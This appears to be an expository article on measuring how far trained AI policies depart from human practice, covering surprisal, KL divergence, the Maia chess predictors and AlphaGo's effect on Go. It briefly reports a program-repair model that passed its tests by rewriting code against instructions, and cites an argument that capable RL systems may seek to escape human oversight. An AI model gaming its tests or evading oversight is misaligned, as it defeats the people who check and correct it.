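# Measuring how far a trained AI policy departs from human practice

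## What it means to measure departure from human practice

Departure from human practice is how much an AI system's choices differ from those people make in the same situations. Researchers have measured it in board games, psychology experiments, programming and office work. Some want a chess program that plays like a person, or a model that can stand in for experimental participants. Others measure it for safety reasons, which account for much of the wider interest in these measurements.

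Imitation learning trains a model to predict what people did in recorded data. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity and an imitator that did so would be a bad imitator. Staying close to human behavior may also be a limitation. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that language models' outputs still follow the human distribution. He contrasts them with AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and surpassed centuries of human theory in 72-hour training runs.

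Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts by making the rewarded ones more likely, and the reward need not refer to people at all. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated humanoid that developed a crazy gait when rewarded for walking, and argues that a far more capable system would probably see an incentive to escape human oversight. Today's language models have been trained both to imitate human text and by reinforcement learning. A reader of Byrnes's post objected that nobody can bound how quickly reinforcement learning dilutes the good behaviour from earlier training, and Byrnes answered that there is now at least some empirical data. Settling the question with such data requires first deciding what to measure.

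A policy is a rule, usually a trained network, that gives a probability to each possible action in a situation. Human practice is how a stated group of people, at a stated skill level and date, act in the same situations. A reference policy is the one that other policies are compared against; some papers call it the anchor or base policy. Departure is how much a policy's choices differ from human practice, whether or not those choices are better.

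### Departure, strength, error and harm

Departure from human practice is easy to confuse with skill at a task. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 vision models on identifying objects from filled silhouettes. Ten people had answered the same questions in an earlier study. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those made errors on the same images as people did, as much as people's errors matched one another's. We can therefore infer rather little from a model's accuracy about how human its answers are.

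Departure from human practice is also distinct from error. Many mistakes are typical of people. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) could partly predict the blunders of online chess players, using networks trained on human games (their move predictor, Maia, is the best known). A correct answer can also be very different from what a person would produce. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to repair faulty programs and rewarded it whenever the repaired program passed its tests. Human programmers make small local edits, but the model learned to pass the tests by rewriting the code from scratch, despite instructions not to. A model trained only to imitate the human repairs made suitably small edits but often failed to fix the bug.

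The size of a policy's departure from human practice does not determine how much harm it does. AlphaGo's move 37, which startled professional Go players in 2016, was a large departure and hurt nobody. A scam email written exactly as human scammers write them hurts people without departing from human practice at all. Cohen and Hutter's argument works because it concerns an outcome so extreme that no human has ever brought it about. Humans have often committed fraud and theft, so closeness to human practice in general offers no protection against them.

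### The basic measures

Suppose people in some position play move A 70% of the time, B 25% and C 5%. Let p(a) be the probability that people choose action a, and q(a) the probability that an agent does.

The simplest measure is move-matching accuracy, which *Chessformer* (2026), a paper on predicting human chess moves, describes as the standard metric for human emulation:

accuracy = (positions where the model's top choice is the move the person played) / (all positions)

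If 70% of human moves are A, 25% are B and 5% are C, an agent that always plays A matches a randomly chosen person's move 70% of the time. Two randomly chosen people match each other only 55.5% of the time (0.70² + 0.25² + 0.05² = 0.555). If every person mixes the moves in these proportions, the agent matches human moves more often than any person does.

*UniMaia* (2026), another chess paper, reports top-move accuracy alongside a variant called expected accuracy, which is the average probability the model gave to the human's move. A model that reproduces the 70/25/5 split perfectly has a top-move accuracy of 70%, the same as the agent that always plays A, because its top choice is also A. Its expected accuracy is 55.5%, while that agent's is 70%. Top-move accuracy therefore cannot distinguish a perfect copy of human play from an agent that always plays the most common move, and expected accuracy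 ranks the perfect copy lower.

Surprisal keeps more of the information. The surprisal of an action is

surprisal(a) = −ln p(a)

so that the less often people choose an action, the higher its value. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Move A carries 0.357 nats, B 1.386 and C 2.996. Averaged over the choices of people themselves, surprisal comes to 0.746 nats, which is the entropy of human choice in this position. Perplexity is the exponential of average surprisal (for a text, the average per token, a token being a word or piece of a word):

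perplexity = exp(average surprisal)

Human play in the example has a perplexity of 2.11 under the human policy, roughly as if people were choosing between two equally likely moves. A run of C moves has a perplexity of 20.

KL divergence, finally, compares two whole policies. It is the average extra surprisal of one policy's actions under another policy, and it comes in two directions:

KL(agent‖people) = Σ q(a) ln [q(a) / p(a)]

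KL(people‖agent) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

KL(agent‖people) is ln(1/0.7), or 0.357 nats, for the agent that always plays A and 2.996 nats for the one that always plays C. The table also includes four other agents, one of which sometimes plays a fourth move, D, that no human plays.

| Agent | Matches a random person | Average surprisal of its moves to people | KL(agent‖people) | KL(people‖agent) |
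|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of people (A 70%, B 25%, C 5%) | 55.5% | 0.746 | 0 | 0 |
| Always A | 70% | 0.357 | 0.357 | infinite |
| A 95%, B 4%, C 1% | 67.6% | 0.424 | 0.201 | 0.325 |
| A 85%, C 15% | 60.3% | 0.753 | 0.330 | infinite |
| Always C | 5% | 2.996 | 2.996 | infinite |
| Copy of people nine times in ten, otherwise D | 50.0% | infinite | infinite | 0.105 |

Average surprisal has the same weakness as matching, since the agent that always plays A scores lower than people do. Average surprisal is the sum of KL(agent‖people) and the agent's own entropy, so an agent can lower it just by becoming more repetitive. Looking for agents whose average is close to the human average does not fully fix this, because the agent that plays A 85% of the time and C 15% has almost exactly the human average but never plays B.

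In *mini-psych-agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave language model agents 25 psychology tasks and scored each choice by its probability under a network trained on data from human participants. One task was the N-back, in which a participant watches a sequence of items and reports whether each one matches the item a fixed number of steps earlier. Always answering "non-match" does no better than chance, yet its average surprisal is 0.249 nats, compared with 0.458 for people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered "non-match" on 96.3% of trials when it had no memory of earlier items. When it had its full history, its balanced accuracy rose from 49.7% to 77.5%, but its average surprisal also rose, from 0.365 to 0.472. Read naively, the higher surprisal would mean that the model became less human as it got better at the task.

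KL divergence does not reward repetition in this way, because it is zero only when a policy copies people exactly. The "non-match" policy has a KL divergence of 0.249 nats from the human model, while agents with memory built on two other language models, DeepSeek and Qwen, scored between 0.042 and 0.197. However, calculating KL divergence requires the agent's probabilities as well as its actions, and GPT-5.6 Luna's interface did not return the probabilities.

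The two directions of KL divergence measure different things, and the last row of the table shows how much they can differ. KL(people‖agent) measures how well the agent covers what people do. The agent that plays D one time in ten covers human moves nearly as well as a perfect copy, so this divergence is only 0.105 nats. KL(agent‖people) measures how far the agent does things that people don't, and it is infinite here because people never play D. If people played D once in a million times, it would still be about 1.06 nats, even though the probabilities of D would differ by only 0.1. Cohen and colleagues favour KL(agent‖people) for safety because it heavily penalises an action to which the reference policy gives almost no probability. They also note that imitation learning can usually give guarantees only for KL(people‖agent).

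This affects what one can infer from perplexity. Byrnes treats following the human distribution of outputs as another way of saying low perplexity, but concedes that the phrase is misleading in some ways, for instance because language models may generalise differently from people in unfamiliar situations. Developers usually report the perplexity of human text under the model, which is a people-first measure. Human play has a perplexity of 2.34 under the agent that sometimes plays D, compared with 2.11 under a perfect copy. Low perplexity is therefore good evidence that a model has learned what people do, but weaker evidence that it does nothing else.

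People-first measures are still useful. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) collected the choices of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and computed the average surprisal of those choices under various language models. Base models, which have been pretrained on text but not trained further, nearly always predicted people better than the assistants and reasoning models that developers had made from them. The average effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. The later models also matched people's answers less often than the base models did, so the difference isn't only due to greater confidence in the same top choices. Such confidence can raise surprisal without changing accuracy. In the table, the agent that plays A 95% of the time has a higher average surprisal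 on people's moves (1.071 nats instead of 0.746), but its top choice is still A and its top-move accuracy is still 70%.

### Whose practice, which choices, and how much people disagree

All of these formulas take the 70, 25 and 5% as given, but those percentages depend on whose choices are counted. Players of different skill choose different moves, so a chess model that fits beginners well must fit masters less well, and a figure for departure means little unless its author names the group. The selection of data also matters. *UniMaia* notes that chess benchmarks commonly leave out the first ten plies of a game (a ply is one move by one player) and moves made under severe time pressure. "Human practice" in those benchmarks is therefore narrower than how people play chess. Often the reference is a model of people rather than the people themselves. Cao and colleagues had little choice but to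 use such a model, because an agent that acts for itself soon reaches situations that few or no participants faced. However, they had checked the model only on situations that people did reach, and they acknowledge that its predictions elsewhere are extrapolations.

Measuring departure also requires deciding what counts as one choice, which could be anything from a single keystroke or token to a whole plan. If the unit is too large, almost everyone appears to depart from everyone else. *Reason to Play* (2026), a study of people learning video games, compared the action sequences of participants on the same level of the same game. In nearly every case, almost all of the sequences had become unique within 10 to 15 steps. A measure that uses too small a unit can miss a pattern that is obvious over a longer stretch. In a planning task called Castle two-step, a GPT-5.6 Luna agent's individual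 choices were more probable under Cao and colleagues' human model than those of actual people. But the agent repeated its previous choice of first door 95.8% of the time, while simulated people did so 49.5% of the time.

Measuring departure in open-ended work also requires choosing which features to compare. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to tell human work from machine work, and warn that such a model may rely on verbosity or formatting if it sees raw text. They compared stories on 15 features such as genre, tone and pacing, and program repairs by the number of tokens changed. A token count cannot distinguish between two equally short repairs based on entirely different ideas.

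Then there is disagreement among people. A match rate of 60% sounds poor until one learns that two people match 55.5% of the time. The figure for people against people, on the same measure and the same items, is the human-to-human baseline, and without it a number for departure has no scale. Some agreement also arises by chance. If two observers are each right on 90% of images, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them (0.81 + 0.01). *Beyond accuracy* (2020), a study of human and machine vision, corrects for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

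κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two observers would score zero if they agreed 82% of the time and 0.5 if they agreed 91% of the time. *HumanVQA* (2026) applied the same statistic to people and models answering questions about pictures. The best models reached a kappa of about 0.4 with the human consensus. When participants could take their time, one participant agreed with the others at 0.51 or 0.63, depending on whether the picture or the question came first, so human disagreement does not account for the models' lower score. When participants saw the picture only briefly, they agreed with one another at 0.37 to 0.39, and a model scoring 0.4 would appear to show no departure from human practice against that baseline.

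Even a baseline of this kind cannot distinguish variation within players from variation between them. The 70/25/5 split could describe players who each vary their moves, or a population in which 70% of players always choose A, 25% always choose B and 5% always choose C. Two random people match 55.5% of the time in either case. An agent that always plays A is more typical than any person if players each vary their moves, but in the divided population it is indistinguishable from most of them. Separating the two cases requires repeated observations of the same people in the same situation. *Reason to Play* recommends that future experiments have participants replay a level after they have mastered it and measure how much each person's play varies.

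## Predicting human chess moves: from Maia to Maia-3

Human chess games are unusually well recorded. *UniMaia* draws on an archive of about 5.2 billion games played between 2013 and 2023 on Lichess, a free chess site, along with the players' ratings. A player's rating rises when they win and falls when they lose, and someone rated 200 points above their opponent should win about 75% of the time. Chess programs, called engines, have outplayed every human for about twenty years. Researchers can therefore compare people at many levels of skill with a policy that is far better than any of them.

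### Maia and the engines

Before Maia, people who wanted a beatable computer opponent usually weakened a strong engine. They could limit how far ahead Stockfish looks, or use a network saved early in the training of Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero. In 2020, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether these weakened engines choose the same moves as weak human players, and built Maia as an alternative.

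Maia has the same kind of network as AlphaZero but learned from human games. There are nine versions, each trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in one band of 100 rating points, from 1100 to 1900. Given a position and the 12 plies before it, a Maia network predicts the next move a person in its band would make. Removing the earlier plies lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Maia doesn't search through continuations as engines do. Adding a small search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, although later researchers found gentler forms of search that avoid this loss of accuracy.

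The tests used 10,000 games from each band, or roughly 500,000 positions. As usual, they excluded the first ten plies, which players often memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, which can be close to random.

Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, depending on its search depth and the players' rating. Every version matched strong players more often than weak ones, including the versions made easy to beat by Lichess-style limits. Reducing the search depth makes Stockfish lose more games, but it doesn't lead it to make the kinds of mistakes weak players make. Leela did better, matching up to 46% of moves, but each version matched players of all ratings about equally well.

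Each Maia network was most accurate on players rated close to its own training band, and the best result was 52.9% of moves predicted correctly. The worst was 46%, when the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. Even that equaled the best result of any Stockfish or Leela version at any of these ratings.

The strongest Leela version chose the same move as the 1900 Maia in 63% of positions, but it never matched people's moves more than 46% of the time. The difference arises because Maia's top choice is the most likely move for a whole band of players, while an individual player often chooses something else. An engine's agreement with a model's top choices can therefore considerably overstate its agreement with people.

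### From Maia-2 to Maia-3 and Otter

Because the nine Maia networks learned separately, their predictions could change erratically with rating. One network might predict a good move, the next a blunder, and the next a good move again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. The probability Maia-2 gave the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original networks. Its average accuracy over three broad skill groups was 53.25%, about 1.9 percentage points above the best single Maia network. Perplexity on human moves fell from 4.67 to 4.07, equivalent to average surprisal falling from about 1.54 to 1.40 nats.

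Maia-2 takes only the current position as input. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduces Allie, which instead processes a game's moves in sequence, as a language model processes words. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game, and tested it against human opponents online. Allie also predicts when people resign and how long they think, and its predicted times correlated at 0.70 with the real ones.

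Zhang and colleagues' test set of 884,049 positions has become a common benchmark. The positions come from Lichess blitz games played in 2022, with the same exclusions as Maia's tests. *Chessformer* says the first ten moves are excluded, but Zhang and colleagues specify the first five moves by each player, which is ten plies.

*Chessformer* introduced Maia-3 in May 2026. The network represents each of the 64 squares separately and learns how they relate to one another, which suits a game where a bishop in one corner can attack the opposite corner. It receives both players' ratings, the current position and the seven positions before it. Its training data are blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025, sampled so that all skill levels count equally. The table gives results on Allie's test set, each with a margin of error of 0.1 points.

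| Model | Human moves matched | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Allie without search | 55.7% | 355 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| Maia (network nearest the player's rating) | 51.6% | 92 million in total |

GPT-3.5 is a general language model that OpenAI did not build for chess. It beats Maia-2 here, perhaps partly because it receives the moves of the game so far. Allie's search makes little difference overall but helps predict the moves of players rated 2300 and above, who presumably calculate further ahead themselves.

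*UniMaia*, also from May 2026, starts from a strong Leela network and leaves it unchanged. A second network uses a written description of the game, such as the players' ratings and the opening, to adjust Leela's output. On Allie's blitz benchmark, the adjustment raised the share of human moves matched from 41.3% to 55.5%. *UniMaia* scored Allie at 56.4% on the same benchmark rather than 55.7%, so its figures don't belong in the table above.

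The newest of these models is Otter, from August 2026. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reports an accuracy of 55.23% for a network of only 15.3 million parameters. That score is slightly below Allie's and nearly two points below Maia-3's, but it comes from a different test. Otter was tested on 1.1 million positions from rapid games, which last longer than blitz, with 100,000 positions from each of 11 rating bands. The test also included the openings. Otter matched 52.09% of moves in the first ten plies, and removing those plies would raise its overall score to about 55.8%. The tests would still differ in players, time limit and mix of ratings, so ranking Otter against Maia-3 would require running both on the same positions.

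The same problem affects Otter's claimed lead of 1.98 points over Maia-2. Kumar S took Maia-2's 53.25% from the earlier paper and did not run Maia-2 on Otter's test set.

### What history, the clock and ratings add

Comparisons within a single paper are safer because the test positions stay the same. A version of Otter given only the board and the ratings scored 47.61%. Adding the last 20 moves raised this to 52.85%, and adding the time limit and remaining clock time raised it to 55.23%. Earlier moves may show what a player is planning or how well they are playing. Clock time matters because players under time pressure blunder more and prefer forcing moves.

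The size of these gains probably depends on the model and the test. For a small version of Maia-3, adding the previous seven positions raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, and going back 31 positions added nothing more. Otter's gain from history is almost four times as large, but its version without history was weak, scoring more than five points below Maia-2's published score. Otter's gain from the clock might also shrink on Allie's test set, which leaves out the moves players made in the worst time trouble.

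Maia-2's predictions depend more on the rating of the player about to move than on the opponent's. Tang and colleagues gave the model the same positions with different ratings. Changing the mover's rating changed the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating changed it in at most 6%. A measurement of departure from human play therefore needs the right rating for the player being compared, but it can tolerate some error in the opponent's.

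### Why so many moves remain unpredictable

Even Maia-3 fails to predict about 43% of moves, partly because the same player won't always make the same choice in the same position, as Tang and colleagues point out. *Chessformer* distinguishes this unpredictability, which no model could remove, from errors that a better model could correct. Weak players' moves are simple to model but erratic, and accuracy on them seems to level off at around 50%. Strong players are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are harder to learn. Maia-3 improved on earlier models without search by up to 5 points for very strong players, and larger networks helped far more with strong play than with weak play.

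This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect and comes from how accuracy changes with rating and network size. Chess games rarely allow a direct test because players seldom face the same position twice after the opening. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) split each player's games into training and test sets and found that by ply 20 the two sets shared fewer than 10% of their positions.

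They estimated how much players differ from one another by training a Maia network further on the games of one person at a time, mostly people with thousands of recorded games. These personal models predicted their own players' moves over 4 percentage points more accurately than the general model did, so at least that much of Maia's error came from treating different people as one average player.

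Given one player's moves from 100 games, the personal models could also pick the right player out of 400 in 98% of cases. They could identify players even from mistakes alone. The results were similar for the later parts of games, where most positions are new, so opening habits can't explain all of this accuracy.

*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) scaled this up with a network built only to identify players. The method converts each game into a list of 512 numbers, averages a player's lists, and finds the known player whose average is most similar. Given 100 games, it identified the correct player among thousands of candidates 98% of the time. It also worked on grandmasters, although it was trained on amateurs' games.

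These results mean that telling an AI's games apart from human games isn't enough to show that the AI departs from human practice. A classifier can also pick out almost any individual person, whose play is human practice. A better test is whether the AI's moves are more unusual than those of the most unusual human players at the same rating, which requires a score for each person as well as an average for the group.

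### How a human-like network's moves differ from an engine's

Match rates also don't show the kinds of moves on which engines and people differ. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) collected 10,000 positions in which Leela and the 1900 Maia recommended different moves. They used these positions to look for biases that chess writers attribute to human players.

Maia recommended more captures, checks and castling moves than Leela did. It also moved knights, bishops and queens more often. Leela recommended more flank moves, which start and finish within the three files on one side of the board. Maia did not avoid backward moves any more than Leela did, although chess writers suggest that people overlook them.

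This comparison describes the differences in terms that chess players can recognise. However, it covers only positions where the two programs disagree, and it uses Maia's moves in place of human moves. If people do avoid retreating but Maia failed to learn this, the comparison would miss the bias. Counting the same kinds of move in human games from the same positions would be a useful check.

### Using a predictor to measure departure

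Match rates can be badly misleading as a measure of how far an engine departs from human practice. *UniMaia* reports that, on Allie's blitz benchmark, the strong Leela network's top choice matched the human move 41.3% of the time, while Allie gave the human's move an average probability of 44.1%. If Allie's probabilities were exactly right, two players with the same rating would choose the same move in the same position 44.1% of the time. By this rough estimate, Leela agrees with a person nearly as often as another person does. But the match rate doesn't measure how far Leela departs from human play in the other 58.7% of positions, where it might play the second most popular human move or one that no person would consider.

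Surprisal distinguishes these cases. One takes positions from human games, sets the predictor to a stated rating r, and looks up the probability p_r that it gives to the engine's move. Scoring human moves in the same way supplies the baseline:

excess surprisal = average of −ln p_r(engine's move) − average of −ln p_r(person's move)

Maia-2's perplexity of 4.07 corresponds to an average surprisal of about 1.40 nats for human moves. An engine averaging 2.40 nats would have an excess of 1 nat, meaning that its moves were typically about 37% as probable as the moves people made. The result has to include the rating because surprisal depends on it. If the predictor gives a move a 2% chance among 1500-rated players and a 20% chance among 2500-rated players, the move's surprisal is 3.9 nats at the lower rating and 1.6 nats at the higher one.

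Repetitive play also lowers this score, so KL(engine‖people) is worth calculating too. This is possible for Leela because its network gives a probability for every move.

#### Errors in the predictor

A weak predictor makes even human moves look unusual. The average surprisal of human moves under a predictor is the entropy of human choice plus KL(people‖predictor), so any error in the predictor raises it. Suppose again that people play A 70% of the time, B 25% and C 5%, but a poor predictor gives probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. A policy that copies people perfectly then scores 1.003 nats, compared with 0.746 under a perfect predictor. Without a human baseline, the difference would look like a departure from human practice.

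Subtracting the human score removes that error but can introduce the opposite one. An engine that always plays C has a true excess of 2.25 nats over people, but an excess of only 0.20 nats under the poor predictor. In the extreme case, a predictor that gives 30 legal moves equal probability assigns every move 3.4 nats, so every player gets the same score.

A predictor can also be wrong about particular moves. If strong players choose a quiet sacrifice 10% of the time and the predictor gives it 1%, an engine that plays it scores 4.6 nats instead of 2.3. Subtracting the human average removes only a small part of this error, because most human players choose another move. Maia-3's large gains in predicting strong players' moves suggest that earlier predictors made such errors, so they may have exaggerated how far engines depart from strong players.

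Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, show that a surprisal score can work poorly when the predictor is simple. They trained seven models, one for each skill group, that predict a move from only the previous four moves and have no representation of the board. They then assigned each game to the group whose model found it least surprising. After 16 plies, this was right 31.7% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. After 100 plies, accuracy on the strongest group had fallen from 43.3% to 15.3%, hardly better than chance. We can't learn much about engines from a score that separates strong and weak human players this poorly.

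Predictors built from engines carry a different risk because they may give engine moves too much probability. When *UniMaia* received ratings far below those in its training data, its predictions shifted back towards stronger play, probably because it contains a Leela network. If the same happens wherever human data are scarce, such a predictor would understate how far an AI policy departs from human play.

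#### Engines without human peers

The strongest human players have ratings of about 3000, and engines are well beyond that, so no human games show how a person of an engine's strength would play. Human data are already thin near the top. Allie's test set has only 205 positions from games rated above 2850, while Maia-2 and Otter group everyone above 2000 together. Maia-3 accepts ratings up to 5000, but it extrapolates from weaker players for ratings beyond the human range.

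Setting the predictor to the highest rating with enough data gives a meaningful comparison, but it doesn't separate two kinds of departure. Some of the engine's moves will have high surprisal because they are better than anything people find, and others because the engine chooses differently from people among equally good moves. Anyone using the measurement for safety would want to know which kind they are looking at. People's own blunders also have high surprisal, and Kumar S notes that Otter systematically underpredicts them.

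Researchers can separate strength from preference by grouping positions by how much the choice of move matters. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used Stockfish to estimate how much the best move improves the chance of winning over the second best. Where that difference is close to zero, either move gives almost the same chance of winning, so an engine's surprisal when it picks one of the two mainly reflects preference. Researchers could also start with engines weakened to a rating of 1500 or 1900, since there are millions of human games at those ratings.

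Choosing which positions to compare is also difficult. The predictor is most reliable on positions from human games, but using only these misses an engine's tendency to steer the game into unfamiliar positions. In the engine's own games, the predictor may be unreliable. Allie's top choice was always legal in human games, but in randomly generated games it was legal only 96.6% of the time when the king was in check. If a predictor sometimes chooses illegal moves in strange positions, its predictions of what people would play there are hard to trust.

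#### Blitz and careful play

Most of these predictors learned from fast games, and players with three minutes on the clock don't show how people play when they think carefully. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the great majority of online games are fast, which makes slower play harder to model. Otter's rapid games allow more time, but Kumar S left out the slowest category because Lichess has too few such games.

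*UniMaia* provides some evidence of how much this could matter. Its benchmarks include 25,000 positions from Lichess and 25,000 from over-the-board games played between 2020 and 2024. Allie, which learned only from blitz, matched 53.9% of moves in the Lichess set and 55.7% in the over-the-board set, so its predictions carry over fairly well. The match rate of the strong Leela network differed much more, at 39.2% on Lichess and 47.7% over the board. Over-the-board players may be stronger as well as slower, and both sets include openings, so the extra thinking time may not be the main cause. Still, Leela's 8.5-point difference between the two sets is larger than the 5.5-point gap between the original Maia and Maia-3.

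## Go after AlphaGo: novelty counts and a changing human record

The Maia networks adjust their predictions for a player's rating but not for the year of the game. The year matters a great deal in Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to enclose more of the board than the other. Professionals changed how they play after a program beat one of the best of them. Historians have collected records of high-level games going back more than four centuries, so researchers can follow the changes move by move.

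### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one. AlphaGo's most famous move was the 37th of the second game. After the match, Google put the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000, which is a surprisal of 9.2 nats.

Google attributed the estimate only to "our data", but it almost certainly came from AlphaGo's policy network. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that DeepMind first trained this network to predict human experts' moves, then refined it with reinforcement learning. Only the network from the first stage estimates what people would do. In an earlier version of AlphaGo, that network learned from 30 million positions played on KGS, an online Go server, and matched 57% of the human moves in a separate test set. Silver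 and colleagues describe the KGS games as amateur, so the "human" in the estimate was probably a strong amateur. A professional may have been more or less likely to play move 37.

Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 estimate for one of Lee's moves, the 78th of the fourth game, which was the only game he won. That probability corresponds to a surprisal of 9.2 nats, which is evidently not enough to tell a machine's move from a person's.

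Moves this improbable may not be very rare. About 325 points are still empty at move 37. If 200 of them each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, a person would choose one of those 200 in 2% of such positions. We therefore can't infer from the probability of one particular move how often people play moves that are equally improbable.

Nobody can check the estimate for move 37 directly, because the position arose only once. But researchers could check the network's low probabilities as a group, by counting how often people play moves that it rates near 1 in 10,000. They could also count how many such moves AlphaGo and Lee each played over the five games. Comparing those two counts would be a fairer test of whether AlphaGo departed further from human play than Lee did, because commentators singled out move 37 for being surprising.

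### Matching professionals and beating them

AlphaGo Zero, the program that Silver and colleagues introduced in 2017, learned Go entirely by playing against itself. For comparison, they trained a second network of the same design to predict the human moves in KGS games. They then tested how often each network's top choice was the move a professional played. (A block is a group of layers, so more blocks mean a larger network.)

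| Network | Training time | Amateur moves matched | Professional moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained, 20 blocks | 3 days | 60.4% | 54.3% |
| Self-play, 20 blocks | 3 days | – | 49.0% |
| Self-play, 40 blocks | 40 days | – | 51.3% |

The human-trained network matched professionals' moves 5.3 percentage points more often than the self-play network of the same size. But when each network guided a search through possible continuations, the self-play version beat the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

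The match rates are weak evidence for this. The human-trained network's accuracy was 6.1 points lower on professional games than on amateur games, a larger difference than the gap between the two networks on professional games. The larger self-play network also matched the professionals' moves more often than the smaller one did, although it belonged to a stronger program.

These percentages describe the networks' first choices, before any search. On the Elo scale, which works like the chess ratings described earlier, the large network was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. The moves that made AlphaGo Zero superhuman came from the search, and their match rate could be quite different.

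The corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero learned are better evidence of a difference in kind. During training it discovered several sequences common in professional play, and later came to prefer variations that professionals had not known. It also learned about ladders, long diagonal chases that end in a capture, only late in its training, whereas human beginners learn about them early.

Facebook AI Research (2019) retrained its open-source program, ELF OpenGo, by the same general method. The program's ability to predict professional moves levelled off after less than 10% of the training time, while its strength kept growing. So its top choices did not move measurably further from professional play as it grew stronger.

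### Counting moves without precedent

A match rate compares a program with people, but people also depart from what earlier players did. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured how early in a game professionals play a sequence of moves found in no earlier recorded game. It used 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game.

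For each game, Shin and colleagues looked for the first move that made the sequence of moves different from the start of every earlier game. If players had produced the first nine moves in that order before, but never the first ten, then move 10 is the novel move. The index is

Novelty Index = 60 − (number of the novel move)

so this game scores 50, and a game that leaves the record at move 6 scores 54.

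To judge the quality of the moves, they used KataGo, an open-source program that is far stronger than any person. In each position KataGo picked its own best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's move. Quality is then

Decision Quality Index = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

with both win rates in percent. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the human's gives 52%, the human's move scores 97. Shin and colleagues had KataGo simulate 10,000 game patterns for each of the 5.8 million moves, or 58 billion in total.

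Move quality changed little between 1950 and 2016 and then rose sharply. The Novelty Index had been drifting downwards, as one would expect, because a new game takes more moves to differ from every earlier game as the record grows. The index jumped after 2016 and 2017.

Novel moves also improved more than other moves did. Adjusted for player and move number, they scored an average of 0.61 points below other moves before AlphaGo and 0.09 points below afterwards. Shin and colleagues think AI may have encouraged players to explore, but they leave open whether the novelty caused the improvement.

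Two findings suggest that players did more than memorise the programs' moves. Quality and novelty both still rose when Shin and colleagues excluded the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. Quality also improved at moves 21 to 50, where players are nearly always in positions they have never seen.

In another check, Shin and colleagues added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the record, dating them just before AlphaGo's victory, so a professional who copied one of those sequences would no longer count as playing something novel. The trend in novelty hardly changed. But this check could miss a lot of copying. At 60 moves per game, 600,000 moves cover only 10,000 games, and 99% of professional games are unique by move 21. A player could easily have memorised a sequence that those games did not include.

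The Novelty Index ignores how common a sequence was, which is a drawback in a measure of departure from human practice. A single game from 1950 is enough to make a sequence count as familiar. The index also compares sequences rather than positions, so reaching a familiar position by an unusual order of moves counts as novel. A player who placed stones at random would depart from recorded games within a few moves and score close to the maximum, so a high score means little without a separate measure of quality.

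### Four centuries of openings

In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) compared whole distributions of openings to measure how common each one was. The data were 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024, from the same archive that Shin and colleagues used. Beheim left out 828 games with at least one AI player, so the results describe changes in human play.

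Beheim first compared games by edit distance, which is the smallest number of substitutions, insertions and deletions that turns one sequence into another. Compared place by place, the sequences A B C D and A X B C D match only at the first move, but inserting X turns the first sequence into the second, so their edit distance is 1. This helps in Go because players often use the same local sequence at different points in a game. Two of Beheim's example games, from 1916 and 2017, share their first three moves, diverge at the fourth and later contain the same run of five moves. Edit distance captures this later resemblance, which the Novelty Index misses because it doesn't count anything after the first novel move.

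Beheim calculated edit distances over the first 50 moves of 6,000 randomly chosen games. The games fell into clusters that largely corresponded to their first few moves. The rest of the analysis therefore reduces each game to Black's first move and White's reply.

One of the measures is the effective number of openings:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of games that use opening i. Like perplexity, it is the exponential of an average surprisal, and it gives the number of equally common openings that would be just as varied. After allowing for the board's symmetry, the archive contains 256 different two-move openings. Eight of them account for 90% of games, and the effective number is 11.1.

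To measure change from one period to the next, Beheim used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average:

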